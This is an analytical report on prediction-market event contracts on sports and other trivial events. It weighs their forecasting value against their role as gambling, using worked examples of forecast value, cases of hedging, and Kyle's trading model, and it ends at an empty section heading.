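# Prediction markets on sports and other trivial events: forecasting tool or gambling

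## What these markets are and what the two sides claim

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The usual product is the event contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Traders will pay more for a contract when they think the event is more likely, so its price can also serve as a forecast. For decades, these markets mostly interested economists and election-watchers. Sport now dominates trading on Kalshi, the largest exchange under US federal regulation, and people disagree about whether the result is mainly a forecasting tool or a gambling business. The sums are large. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) takes its headline figure from the investment firm a16z crypto, which counts "notional" volume. This normally values each contract at its $1 payout rather than the price the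 buyer paid.

### A contract at 40 cents

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if the Lakers win tonight, and the price is 40 cents. Someone who buys 100 contracts for $40 collects $100 if the Lakers win, a profit of $60, and loses the $40 if they don't. The $100 is made up of the buyer's $40 and the $60 staked by whoever took the other side, buying 100 "No" contracts at 60 cents each.

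The link between 40 cents and 40% comes from the buyer's arithmetic. If the Lakers' true chance of winning is *p*, the average profit on one contract, in dollars, is

*p* × 0.60 − (1 − *p*) × 0.40 = *p* − 0.40.

That is positive when *p* is above 40% and negative when it is below. People who think the Lakers' chances are higher than 40% have a reason to buy, which raises the price, and people who think they are lower have a reason to buy "No", which lowers it. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances.

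The price is only a rough estimate of the probability. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) describes a 40-cent price as "meant to represent" a 40% chance, and the caution is sensible. A rich trader's opinion counts for more than a poor one's because it has more money behind it, and a fan may buy out of loyalty. Fees also make the price a less exact guide. The American Institute for Boys and Men, a research group that has surveyed the industry, puts the fee for an immediate trade in one Kalshi market at between 7 cents and $1.75 per 100 contracts, with the highest fees near a price of 50 cents (AIBM, 2026). At $1.75 per 100 contracts, the Lakers buyer needs a chance of almost 42% to break even.

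Traders can sell a contract before the outcome is known. On 10 September 2024, the day Kamala Harris debated Donald Trump, traders on Polymarket, the other large exchange, gave her about a 46% chance of winning the presidency, and by the next morning almost 50%. Someone who bought at 46 cents and sold at 50 made 4 cents a contract before fees, and kept that profit even though Harris lost in November.

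### How an exchange differs from a sportsbook

A sportsbook sets the odds and takes the other side of its customers' bets, so it makes its money from their losses. An exchange matches traders with one another and charges a fee whoever wins. The two can look much the same on a phone to a fan betting $40 on the Lakers.

Every trade on an exchange needs someone to post a price and wait, and that is usually a market maker rather than another fan. A market maker is a professional that continuously offers to buy and sell, and earns from the gap between the two prices. AIBM names the trading firms Susquehanna and Jump Trading as examples, and Kalshi runs its own market-making team, which a co-founder says gets no inside information. Casual bettors on an exchange therefore often face a better-equipped opponent, much as they do at a sportsbook. The exchange adds competition, since several market makers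 can undercut one another's prices.

Sportsbooks and exchanges differ more sharply in how they treat winners. A sportsbook that loses money to a skilled customer can cut that customer's maximum bet or close the account, and the statistician Harry Crane says in *Prediction Markets*, a 2026 essay that sets out both sides, that most do. Market makers on an exchange cannot do this to traders who beat them. This matters for forecasting because a price can reflect what skilled people know only if they are free to trade on it. But Crane concedes that sportsbook odds tend to be accurate anyway, because bookmakers copy one another's movements and the better-informed ones lead. This weakens the point for sport, since an exchange adds little information about a game that already has decent odds.

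A trader on an exchange can exit a position early by selling to whoever offers the best price. Many sportsbooks offer a similar "cash-out", but the bookmaker sets the terms and takes a further margin. The difference in cost is smaller than this suggests, because most exchanges charge a fee on both buying and selling.

Prediction exchanges and sportsbooks look similar on screen, but US law treats them differently. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and swaps, oversees exchanges such as Kalshi, while the states regulate sportsbooks. The minimum age is 18 on the exchanges and 21 for sports betting in most states. States are disputing this arrangement in court.

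### From Iowa to the Super Bowl

In 1988 Jesse Jackson won Michigan's Democratic presidential contest, which the polls had not predicted. Three economists at the University of Iowa, Robert Forsythe, Forrest Nelson and George Neumann, wondered whether a market would have done better, as Nelson recalls in the university's *Iowa Electronic Markets lets traders sell futures on election candidates* (2016). They opened one in time for that year's general election. About 100 people across campus traded, and their prices came closer to the final vote shares than most polls did. The project became the Iowa Electronic Markets and stayed small by design. It makes no profit and limits each trader to $500 per election cycle. By September 2016 some 2,100 traders had put about $267,000 into that year's election markets.

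Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, proposed in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990) that scientists bet on disputed questions and that the public treat the odds as the expert consensus. He argued that academic life rewards people for being popular when it should reward them for being right. By his own account in *Idea Futures* (1996), he had the idea in the autumn of 1988 and later found that others had published similar ones before him. His mechanism is nearly the same as a modern event contract. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and the other worth $10 if it does not. The bank runs no risk, because exactly one coupon will pay. If the rain coupon then sells for $3.20, the market's estimate of the chance of rain is 32%.

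Hanson complained that society already had good odds on horse races and football, but none on important questions of science and technology. When an interviewer at the Cato Institute asked him whether prediction markets were just betting markets applied to a wider range of topics, he answered, "Pretty much, yeah." In 1990 he responded to the objection about compulsive gamblers by saying that science questions generally take too long to settle to offer much "action". That is a fair defence of a market on the mass of the neutrino, but it doesn't apply to a contract on a game that ends in three hours.

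Hanson later proposed using markets to guide decisions and even to choose government policies. In 2003 the Pentagon, with his advice, started a scheme in which experts on the Middle East could bet $100 on political and economic events. It dropped the scheme after two senators accused it of offering terrorism futures.

*Statement on Prediction Markets* (Arrow, Forsythe and colleagues, 2007), the economists' best-known intervention, came a few years later and asked US regulators to create a safe harbour in which certain small-stakes markets could operate without fear of gambling law. The 24 signatories included the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and Thomas Schelling. They wanted it designed so that "socially valuable prediction markets can get in, but gambling markets cannot". A 2008 version in *Science* proposed non-profit exchanges, a cap of perhaps $2,000 a year for each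 participant, and contracts on any "economically meaningful" event, which the signatories presumed would exclude the results of sports events. Not every signatory necessarily wanted those limits for their own sake. Hanson, who signed, explained on his blog Overcoming Bias that he preferred the plan to the status quo but might still prefer other plans to it. The appeal itself, however, supports small research markets on consequential questions, not commercial betting on games.

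Kalshi, a commercial exchange, got its CFTC licence in 2020 and won a court case in 2024 that let it list election contracts. On 22 January 2025, Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2025) announced a contract on whether a given team would win a given title, to be listed the next day. The company could list it so quickly because federal rules let an exchange certify for itself that a new product complies with the law. Front Office Sports' *Prediction Market Company Kalshi to Launch Super Bowl Betting* reports that a rival, Crypto.com, had done the same a few weeks earlier and had refused a CFTC request to take its contracts down during a review. Within days of Kalshi's announcement, a reporter in Texas, where sports betting is illegal, had legally bought a $9 contract on the Super Bowl, according to Axios' *Prediction markets bring Super Bowl to states without sports betting*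 (2025).

### What makes an event trivial

In this report, an event is trivial if its probability matters to few decisions other than bets on it, however much people care about the result. Millions of people care who wins a league game, but hardly any of them would do anything differently, apart from betting, if they learned beforehand that the home team's chance of winning was 55% rather than 45%.

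The typical trivial market is on the score of an ordinary game, but the exchanges list many other kinds. Crane found $62,000 of trading in a so-called mention market on whether the president would say "discombobulator" in his State of the Union address. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (January 2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who had long promoted prediction markets, points to a $686,000 market on how many times Elon Musk would post in a single week. He also describes how Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto company Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out the words that traders had bet he or his colleagues would say. Armstrong called it trolling. He could settle the contracts on a whim with no consequence for the business, which suggests that the answer mattered little.

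Neither a contract's subject category nor its structure shows whether it is a forecasting tool or a gamble. Consumer Choice Center's *3 Good Things Prediction Markets Can Do For Us* (2026), which is friendly to the industry, describes a contract on the Oscar for best actor as closer to pure recreation, and one on the length of a government shutdown as informative about the wider economy. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Should the Rules Be Different When Prediction Markets Play Sportsbook?* (2026), finance scholar David Krause observes that a contract on a team's victory and one on inflation can have the same structure but quite different economic functions.

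Some sports results matter to some businesses. In 2022 Jim McIngvale, who owns a furniture chain in Houston, promised to refund certain purchases if the Houston Astros won baseball's World Series. That exposed him to about $50 million in refunds, so he bet roughly $10 million on the Astros through a sportsbook at 7.5 to 1. They won, he paid the refunds, and he collected $75 million. The risk was real, though his own promotion had created it. Bookmakers also have a use for sports contracts. One of them, Underdog, announced in October 2025 that it planned to offset some of its own exposure on Kalshi. The event is still trivial by the definition above, since the exposure exists only because people had bet.

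### The claims on each side

"Forecasting tool" and "gambling" are both bundles of separate claims, and evidence for one item in a bundle often does nothing for the next.

The exchanges' boldest claim is that their prices are useful in themselves. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, advertises prediction markets as "truth machines", and Polymarket's, Shayne Coplan, has called his the most accurate thing mankind has. Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal prediction market, quotes both men in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) and separates two questions that the slogans combine: whether the forecasts are accurate, and whether anyone other than a bettor wants them. For a trivial event, it is almost by definition harder to show that non-bettors want the forecast than that it is accurate.

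A more modest argument for these markets is that sport is a good place to test forecasting methods. Games end on a known date with a result that nobody disputes, and there are thousands of them a year, so researchers can learn quickly whether a method works. On this view, the experiment can be worthwhile even if a forecast of tonight's score is useless. But a method that works for games may not work for wars or epidemics, which are rarer and harder to define.

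The cross-subsidy claim is that betting on trivial events pays for markets on events that matter, or brings traders to them. This is somewhat plausible as a business plan. Schwarz stocked Google's market with entertaining questions to attract users, and its 2005 predecessor had done the same. Whether this works on public exchanges is an empirical question, and Schwarz thinks growth in sports betting on Kalshi and Polymarket has not consistently spilled over to other markets. Hanson's 1990 paper contains a related but different idea. He expected popular betting to subsidise professional research on whatever question the public was betting on. By that logic, careless bets on football might make the odds on football more accurate, but they would not improve the odds on a bank failure.

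Defenders also say that event contracts let people hedge, or take a position that pays out when something else in their life or business goes badly. A firm that fears higher taxes under a Democratic Congress, for example, could buy contracts on a Democratic victory. Hedging can work even if nobody reads the price as a forecast, but it requires people with something to hedge and enough trading for them to buy protection without moving the price against themselves. The day before one round of the 2026 college basketball tournament, Crane found only $17,000 of trading on Polymarket in the game between St. John's and Duke.

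"To me, this is clearly gambling," says Thomas Reeg, who runs the casino company Caesars, which competes with these markets. Trade analysts with less at stake say much the same. Gouker and Ramsey (2026), in *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing*, write that some online betting customers shop for the best price but "most people just wanna gamble". Mansour replies that if his customers are gambling, then so is the entire financial market. The comparison has some merit. Hanson made the same point about stock-market speculators in 1990, and argued that their bets are still useful because they produce informative prices and let other people shed risk. But Mansour's reply holds only to the extent that his customers' bets have such benefits, and it is hard to say what those would be for a contract on whether a speech will include a certain word.

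Critics also argue that the forecasts inform almost no decisions, even on serious subjects. Alexander predicted that large, lightly regulated markets on world events would revolutionise society. Such markets now exist, but he reports feeling no such change. He offers several explanations, including that news organisations have been slow to cite the prices and that the exchanges offer markets on the wrong questions.

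Finally, critics say that the losses and the addiction are real. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) quotes at length from a New York City Council inquiry that includes loss figures from Kalshi itself. Individual account holders in the city lost a net $52.5 million between January and the start of November 2026, while institutional accounts made large gains. The average loss across the 484,000 individual accounts was a little under $110, but it was about $175 for 18-to-20-year-olds and roughly $100 for everyone older. These averages don't show how many people lost nothing or how many lost more than they could afford. Net losses also don't measure addiction, which takes a different kind of study.

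The critics' claims could all hold even if the prices were accurate. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes two roles for prediction markets, as a betting system and as a way of pooling information, and one market can fill both. Alexander calls the current boom "mostly degenerate gambling" but, in the same post, trusts Polymarket's 20% chance that Iran's supreme leader would be out of power by the end of the month. Racetrack betting is an older example. People regard it as gambling, yet the crowd's odds on the horses are rather good, as Hanson noted in 1990.

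## Theory: when a forecast is worth having

A forecast can be accurate without being useful. The meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished a forecast's quality from its value in *What is a good forecast* (1993). Quality is how closely the forecast matches what happens, and value is the extra benefit people get by using it to make decisions. An example from the World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Its quality is high, but it has little value because everyone already expects clear skies. Economists measure a forecast's value as the difference between how well a decision turns out, on average, with the forecast and without it, which they call the value of information.

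### A worked example

Suppose a firm can stock up on goods that will sell only if a certain event happens. It gains 100 if the event happens and loses 50 if it doesn't. The firm thinks the chance is 30%, so stocking up is worth, on average,

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5.

The firm therefore does nothing and gets 0.

Now suppose that a prediction market opens, and that by the time the firm has to decide, the price will show a chance of either 60% or 0%, equally often and accurately. At 0% the firm still does nothing. At 60% it stocks up, which is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 on average. The decision is now worth an average of 20 across the two cases, compared with 0 without the market, so the information is worth 20. A perfect forecast would be worth 30, because the firm would gain 100 in the 30% of cases where the event happens and never lose anything.

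The price helps the firm only if it can change what the firm does, and even a perfect forecast is worth nothing to someone with no action to take. Stocking up pays when the chance is above one in three, so a market that moved between 28% and 32% would be worth nothing to this firm, even though its prices contained real information. The value also depends on the stakes. If the loss were 200 instead of 50, the firm would need a chance above two in three before it acted, and the market that shows 60% or 0% would be worthless to it, even though the prices would be just as accurate.

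The firm may already have a free forecast. Suppose it is 50% half the time and 10% the other half. The firm would stock up only at 50%, where doing so is worth 25, so the free forecast makes the decision worth 12.5 on average. If the market price already reflects everything in the free forecast, the market adds only 7.5 rather than 20.

*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to real prices and finds that the market contains information that free public forecasts lack. When the US government's blended forecast, the NBM, updates, it moves towards the existing market price about four times as much as the market moves towards it. This establishes an improvement in quality, but the improvement has value only if it changes what somebody does about tomorrow's temperature.

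### Private profit and public value

A bettor acts on a forecast by betting, and a more accurate one can make the bettor rich. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, explained why this need not benefit anyone else. He imagined a community of identical people who own rights to next year's corn. There is a 60% chance of a good year, in which each person gets 200 units, and a 40% chance of a bad one, in which each gets 80. They can trade claims on good-year corn and bad-year corn, but they can't plant or store any.

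Someone who learns that the year will be good can sell his claims on bad-year corn, which only he knows are worthless, and use the money to buy 133 more units of good-year corn. He gains at his neighbours' expense. If everyone learns the news at once, prices adjust and each person ends up with as much corn as before. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for this public forecast.

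He then let each person give up one unit of corn now for 2.5 more units next year, but they had to choose in advance whether to receive the extra corn if next year was good or if it was bad. Without the forecast, they choose the bad year, because corn is scarcer then and worth more. If they all learn that the year will be good, they switch, and the community gets extra corn it would otherwise have missed. The same forecast is now valuable because people can change what they produce in response.

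Betting on an ordinary game is much closer to the first case, because one trader's profit is another's loss and nobody else is affected. Hirshleifer also pointed out that effort spent getting information is wasteful in that case, even if it is profitable for the person who gets it. By this reasoning, a trading firm's statisticians raise the cost of a football market without increasing its social benefit. But the model leaves out any enjoyment people get from betting.

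Exchanges have a reason to supply so many forecasts of this kind. In the Cato Institute's 2026 podcast *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson observes that traders pay for the markets while readers get the prices free, so the topics follow what traders enjoy. He would like people who need a forecast to subsidise a market on it. He also thinks the most valuable markets would be tied directly to a decision. For example, if market prices give a politician a 60% chance of nomination and a 30% chance of becoming president, they imply a 50% chance of victory if nominated, which is useful to a party choosing its candidate.

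### A game, a championship, an interest rate and an epidemic

The stadium, the broadcaster and the local bars plan for an ordinary game using the fixture list, not the home team's chances of winning. The coach cares about winning, but to pick a line-up he needs to know how his chances differ between line-ups, which a single price on the result doesn't show. Anyone who does want the probability can look up a sportsbook's odds for free. In Econlib's *Will Commodifying Sports Last* (2026), an economist sees huge value in forecasts of recessions but much less in a better forecast of how many passes one American football player will catch.

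Exchanges also update their prices during games, but speed has value only if somebody can use it. In *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2012), the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl discuss a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York that saved traders three milliseconds. A farmer choosing between corn and wheat gains nothing from getting prices that much sooner. Posner and Weyl suggest judging a market's speed against the speed of the real decisions that depend on it. Electricity futures may need to move within seconds because automated generators respond to them. It is hard to think of a real decision that needs such fast updates on a basketball game.

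A championship matters to a few more people. A clothing company has to decide how many winners' shirts to print, and a city may want to plan a parade. They need a forecast days or weeks ahead, and the probability affects what they should do. But bookmakers offer odds on major titles long before the final, so the exchange adds only the difference between its price and theirs. That difference doesn't help the company if it would print the same number of shirts at 43% as at 41%.

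Interest-rate decisions affect far more people, including families choosing a mortgage and companies deciding when to borrow. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Sports dominate prediction markets*, which defends sports contracts, concedes that a contract on a Federal Reserve decision may trade less than one on a football game and still produce much more significant information. But a market on a serious subject can add very little when good forecasts already exist, as they do for interest rates. Schwarz points out in Asterisk that futures prices, a Bloomberg survey and professional economists already provide them, and that prediction markets mostly repeat them faster. The speed may help a bond trader, but it does little for a family with a month to choose a mortgage.

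An epidemic is the most promising of the four. Hospitals, schools and travellers would all act differently if they knew what was coming, the stakes are high, and the free alternatives are often poor. A hospital needs weeks of warning, since it can't train nurses overnight. Schwarz cancelled a trip in February 2020 after reading about COVID-19 on Metaculus, and so avoided being stranded. The information was valuable because it changed what he did, though it came from a forecasting site that doesn't use betting.

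When Kalshi did list weekly COVID contracts in 2021, they averaged only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a certain level, and they did. A single miss proves little, since 3% events sometimes happen, but Schwarz reports several big misses. A hospital that trusted a bad price could end up worse off than one that had never seen it, even though in theory a forecast can't be worth less than nothing, because the user can ignore it.

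### Hedging against a result

In *The house doesn't always win*, Swedberg (2026) lists hedging as one of the differences between prediction markets and recreational gambling. The basic theory is sound, because most people would accept a small certain cost to avoid a large possible loss, and someone else may be better placed to bear that loss. Posner and Weyl say a trade is a real hedge when the two sides have different exposures to a risk and the trade reduces their combined exposure.

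In June 2026 a Manhattan bar called The Jeffrey promised free drinks if the New York Knicks won the first game of the basketball finals. According to Hoffman (2026), in *Hedging a $15,000 New York Knicks bar tab on Kalshi*, the owner spent $5,000 on contracts that would pay about $8,000 if the Knicks won, or about half the tab he expected to cover. The contracts cost about 37 cents each, so the $8,000 must be roughly his profit after getting the $5,000 back. Taking the expected tab as $15,000, his position relative to a normal night was:

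| | Knicks win | Knicks lose |
|---|---|---|
| Without the contracts | −$15,000 | $0 |
| With the contracts | −$7,000 | −$5,000 |

The profit covers only half the tab, but the hedge removes most of the risk by shrinking the gap between the two outcomes from $15,000 to $2,000. The promotion costs the bar about $5,500 on average with or without the hedge.

The risk manager Aaron Brown argues in RealClearMarkets' *Kalshi Fills a Harberger Triangle With Tequila* (2026) that drinks with a 37% chance of being free are just drinks at 37% off. If the customers sold the bar its contracts, each selling enough to cover her own tab, every customer would end up paying the bar 63% of her bill, whoever won. The bar could have got the same result by offering a 37% discount, without paying Kalshi's fees. Brown adds that the bar created the risk itself, and that an ongoing business can bear the risk of losing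 one night's takings anyway.

His algebra is right, but it leaves out the promotion's appeal. A 37% coupon would probably not have drawn the same crowd or newspaper coverage. Still, that appeal makes the contract more a marketing expense than a form of protection, much like the furniture seller's World Series bet.

Other exposures don't depend on a promotion. A sponsor may owe a team a bonus for winning a title, and a university may owe one to its coach. An event contract suits these cases well because the same result triggers both the debt and the payout. Kalshi also suggests that hotels could hedge against the local team's elimination, but the payout would track a hotel's losses less closely. The hotel might fill up with a conference after the team loses, or stay half-empty after it wins. Hedging is even harder for a city, which might not know which side of the contract to buy, because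 a title brings both a bill for policing the parade and extra tax from visitors.

In 2026, the Spanish football club Osasuna stood to lose broadcast and ticket income if it was relegated to a lower division. It bought $7 million of cover, and the risk was eventually traded on Kalshi. Semafor's *A soccer team bet against itself* called this the club's own bet, but in Semafor's *When does a hedge become a bet* the club says it bought standard cover from the firm Howden and had no dealings with Kalshi. The trading firm Susquehanna took the other side and reportedly made more than $1 million when Osasuna avoided relegation.

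A hedge of that size needs a liquid market, or at least one very rich counterparty. The $17,000 that had traded on St. John's against Duke would have been far too little. The contract also has to cost less than ordinary insurance, after fees and payments to middlemen. Lloyd's of London already insures this kind of risk, and Semafor gives no competing quote, so it is unclear whether Kalshi was cheaper. Posner and Weyl would credit a new product only with its improvement over the next-best way to insure, and the same rule applies to forecasts.

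They would also weigh the hedging against the speculation that comes with it. Most sports contracts would fare badly by that standard, since fans rarely lose income when their team loses. Hedgers do need speculators to trade with, but that justifies only as much speculation as they need, and only in the markets where they need it.

### Betting for fun

Perhaps none of this matters if people enjoy betting. Hanson points out in the podcast that society lets people pursue acting careers despite terrible odds and spend heavily on unproductive hobbies, and he doubts that sports betting is especially harmful. Enjoyment is a benefit that economists should count. If a fan would pay up to $15 for the excitement that a bet adds to an evening, and the bet costs her $5 on average, she is $10 better off.

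But the same argument would justify a slot machine, so it supports legal gambling in general, not the claim that these markets are forecasting tools. The fan's gain also depends on her alternatives. If a sportsbook would have given her the same evening for $7, the exchange has made her only $2 better off. Posner and Weyl note that people who like to gamble already have cheaper ways to do it than financial markets. Their remark predates today's sports exchanges, which according to Econlib tend to charge lower fees than casinos, so the comparison may now favour the exchanges.

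Spending is also a poor measure of enjoyment if people misjudge their chances. Suppose two fans each believe that their own team has a 60% chance of winning, and each stakes $50 against the other. Each expects to make $10, but together they will only break even, before fees. They may both be glad they bet if they did it for the thrill. But if they bet because they expected a profit, at least one of them is mistaken, and the trade is no evidence that both are better off. The argument from entertainment therefore works best for people who know that they will probably lose and can afford to.

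Spectators with no bet and no decision to make may also enjoy watching a team's chances swing from 20% to 80% in the market's prices. This is an exception to the rule that a forecast has value only by informing decisions, but sportsbook odds can provide the same enjoyment.

### Forecasts that might turn out to be useful

Defenders can also say that nobody knows in advance which forecasts will matter. In *FDA for financial innovation*, the economist John Cochrane (2012) made a similar argument against Posner and Weyl, who wanted a regulator to approve new financial products the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. He argued that a drug regulator has a clear definition of success and can test for it with randomised trials, but a financial regulator has neither. He was writing about separating hedging from speculation, but judging which forecasts matter raises the same difficulty.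 For example, a contract on whether a basketball season will finish on time looks trivial in most years, but in early 2020 it would have been a forecast about the epidemic.

This is a good reason to be careful about banning whole categories. It also means that a small chance of being useful can justify listing a market. A market with a one-in-a-thousand chance of improving a decision by $1 million is worth $1,000 on average, which could easily exceed the cost of listing it.

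The argument is much weaker for the contracts that people trade most. A forecast of tonight's score expires tonight, so any unexpected use for it has to turn up within hours. But a contract on a bank failure or a new disease can go unnoticed for months before it becomes important.

It is hard to know in advance which forecasts will prove useful, which is also a reason to spread attention widely, including to dull subjects. Exchanges that follow their traders' tastes tend to concentrate attention on the subjects traders enjoy. They may list thousands of questions, but a question with almost no trading is unlikely to produce a good forecast when somebody needs one.

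## Theory: whether gamblers' money makes prices more accurate

Trading on an exchange is zero-sum before fees, since every dollar one trader wins comes from another. A trader who spends a week researching a question can therefore profit only if someone who knows less takes the other side, and it is not obvious why anyone would.

Suppose two professionals have studied tonight's Lakers game, and a contract on it is priced at 40 cents. One offers to buy 10,000 contracts. The other has no team loyalty and nothing to hedge, so she would sell only to make a profit. His offer suggests that he has found something out and that the contract is probably worth more than 40 cents, so she should refuse. He would be just as suspicious of an offer from her. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that, under strict conditions, such traders never trade. They must start with the same beliefs,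 know that everyone involved is rational, and have nothing to gain from the trade except each other's money.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a related problem in 1980. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could earn back the cost of research. People would stop doing it, and prices would no longer reflect that information. So prices have to be somewhat wrong for research to be profitable, and somebody has to lose the money that pays for it.

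Noise traders trade for fun, out of loyalty, or for other reasons unconnected with information about the event. In the Cato Institute podcast, Hanson calls them sheep and informed traders wolves. Informed traders gain nothing on average from trading with one another, so they go where the noise traders are. He concludes that more noise traders attract more informed traders, who also work harder to get information, and that prices become more accurate. If he is right, having many gamblers in a market improves its forecasts.

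### Savers, gamblers and sharps

In *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024), Nick Whitaker and Zachary Mazlish used similar reasoning to explain why prediction markets had stayed small. They divided traders in financial markets into savers, who want to build wealth, gamblers, who want thrills, and "sharps", who want to profit from better analysis. The stock market has plenty of savers, who accept a slightly worse price in order to invest. Sharps compete to profit from that small loss, which keeps prices accurate. But savers have no reason to hold event contracts, because these zero-sum bets don't grow in value over time the way company shares do.

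Gamblers don't mind a zero-sum bet, but they want it to finish soon. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a single match under way at the Napoli Cup, a tournament with no players from the world's top 86. Even in the 2020 US presidential election, 42% of the betting before the vote came in the final week. Most questions that matter to policymakers take months to settle and lack the fans that sports have.

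Without savers or gamblers, sharps can trade only with one another and have no weaker traders to profit from. The market is also too small to be worth their time. A 10% edge in a $50 million market is worth $5 million, half as much as a 1% edge in a $1 billion market. Whitaker and Mazlish concluded that liquid markets on a wide range of important topics would not work without subsidies, and that prediction markets would not grow dramatically even if every legal barrier were removed.

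They underestimated how many gamblers prediction markets would attract. Richard Hanania, in *Prediction markets need prestige*, credits their essay with changing his mind about these markets, but points out that trading grew rapidly from mid-2025, once the US government had in effect legalised them. Exchanges found that they could list an endless supply of questions that settle quickly, and that many people would gamble on them, including on subjects other than sport. Hanania thinks the essay still holds for the slow, difficult questions that first interested him, such as which economic system is best for growth. The boom also fits the essay's account of what gamblers like.

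A newsletter reply, *Disagreements with Work In Progress Article "Why prediction markets aren’t popular"*, objects that weather derivatives have the same problems as prediction markets but still have a working market. The example is good, but Whitaker and Mazlish answer such objections by pointing out that options and currency contracts are also zero-sum in dollars, and professionals trade them in huge amounts, partly because many of the buyers are hedging and will accept a small average loss. An energy company insuring itself against a warm winter can therefore support a market just as a gambler can.

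Another objection, from a reader's comment under Hanania's essay, is that Kalshi pays interest on money tied up in eligible positions. The interest makes it less costly for a skilled bettor to hold a mispriced contract for a long time. It won't attract savers, since they can earn interest elsewhere without betting.

### Kyle's model

Hanson's claim that sheep make prices more accurate has two steps. Noise traders make information more profitable, and the profit brings more information into the price. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) provides the standard model for examining these steps. Its simplest version has one round of trading and three kinds of participant. An informed trader knows exactly what the contract will pay. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Market makers see the total of everyone's orders but can't tell who sent which. They set the price and take the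 other side.

Kyle assumes that a contract's final value follows a bell curve, so his algebra fits a contract that pays $1 per point better than one that pays $1 or nothing. Suppose a contract pays $1 for every point a basketball team scores tonight. The expected score is 100 points, so the starting price, *p*₀, is $100. The standard deviation of the score, *s*, is 10 points. The noise traders' net order, *u*, averages zero, with a standard deviation *z* of 1,000 contracts.

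The informed trader knows the final value, *v*, and chooses how many contracts to buy, *x*. The market makers set the price at

*p* = *p*₀ + λ(*x* + *u*),

where λ (lambda) is how far each extra contract of buying moves the price. They raise the price when orders to buy come in because the buyer may know something. The informed trader can't see the noise traders' orders, so she counts on their average, which is zero. Her expected profit is

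*x*(*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*),

which is highest when *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/2λ. With that order she expects to push the price exactly halfway to the true value. If she bought more, she would raise the price of all her contracts and lose more than the extra ones earned her.

The market makers know that she reasons this way. Competition forces their average profit to zero, so the price has to equal their best estimate of the value, given the total orders they see. The lecture notes *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information* work through the algebra, which gives

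λ = *s*/2*z* and *x* = (*z*/*s*)(*v* − *p*₀).

In the example, λ is half a cent per contract. If the trader knows that the team will score 110, she buys 1,000 contracts, expects a price of $105, and makes $5,000 on average. The noise traders lose that $5,000.

If the noise doubles, so that *z* is 2,000, each contract moves the price half as far, because the market makers have more reason to think that a given order is only noise. The informed trader then buys 2,000 contracts. She still expects a price of $105, and her profit doubles to $10,000. The price is no more accurate than before. In both cases it removes half of the original uncertainty, measured as variance, because she increases her orders enough to keep their share of the total the same.

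The figure of one half applies only to a single round of trading. When Kyle allows continuous trading, the informed trader spreads out her orders, and all her information reaches the price by the end. Doubling the noise still doubles her profit and leaves prices unchanged.

Extra noise can even make prices less accurate. Kyle notes that his result depends on the informed trader being indifferent to risk. A more cautious trader, or one with too little money, wouldn't double her bet when the noise doubled, so noise would make up more of the total.

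### What the extra profit buys

Gamblers improve the price, then, only if their losses pay for information that would not otherwise have reached it. One way this can happen is that more people decide to become informed. A standard extension of the model has *n* traders who all know the value and compete with one another. Each then makes an average profit of

*sz*/((*n* + 1)√*n*),

and the price leaves 1/(*n* + 1) of the original variance unexplained. Competition helps because none of them can hold back to protect a good price when the others won't.

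Suppose the research needed to learn the value costs each trader $2,200, and that traders enter as long as they can cover that cost. With *s* still at 10 points, the outcomes are:

| Noise (*z*, in contracts) | Informed traders who enter | Uncertainty left in the price |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 100% |
| 500 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 33% |
| 2,000 | 3 | 25% |
| 4,000 | 6 | 14% |

This supports Hanson, but noise makes the biggest difference in a market that has almost none, where it determines whether anyone does the research at all. Going from 250 to 500 contracts removes half the uncertainty, while going from 2,000 to 4,000 removes only another 11 percentage points. A popular football game, which professional bettors and competing bookmakers already study, is presumably far down the table, so another million casual bettors should improve its price very little.

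Much of the extra research is duplicated. In the bottom row, six traders spend a total of $13,200 to learn the same fact. Hirshleifer warned about this kind of waste, and it is waste unless the more accurate price helps someone make a decision. But real traders would learn different facts, so the model probably understates what a larger crowd can add to a complicated question.

A single informed trader may also do more research when there is more profit to be made. Viswanathan and Xing (2026) add costly research to Kyle's model and let the trader decide how much to do. When noise trading falls, she has less profit to make and learns less. Lou and Rahi (2021), in *Information, Market Power and Welfare*, study a different model, in which some traders are informed and others try to work out from the price what the informed ones know. In that model, a bigger market increases the incentive to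 produce information but does not make the price more informative. A large trading volume is therefore weak evidence of an accurate price. In the Asterisk data, busier markets were more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days.

A market with little trading can have an obviously wrong price that nobody corrects, because correcting it earns too little. Whitaker and Mazlish give the example of a contract priced at 50 cents that a well-informed trader thinks is worth 60. If $100 of buying is enough to push the price to 60 cents, she can expect to earn only a few dollars for her research, and she has to fill in another tax form.

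### Manipulators as noise traders

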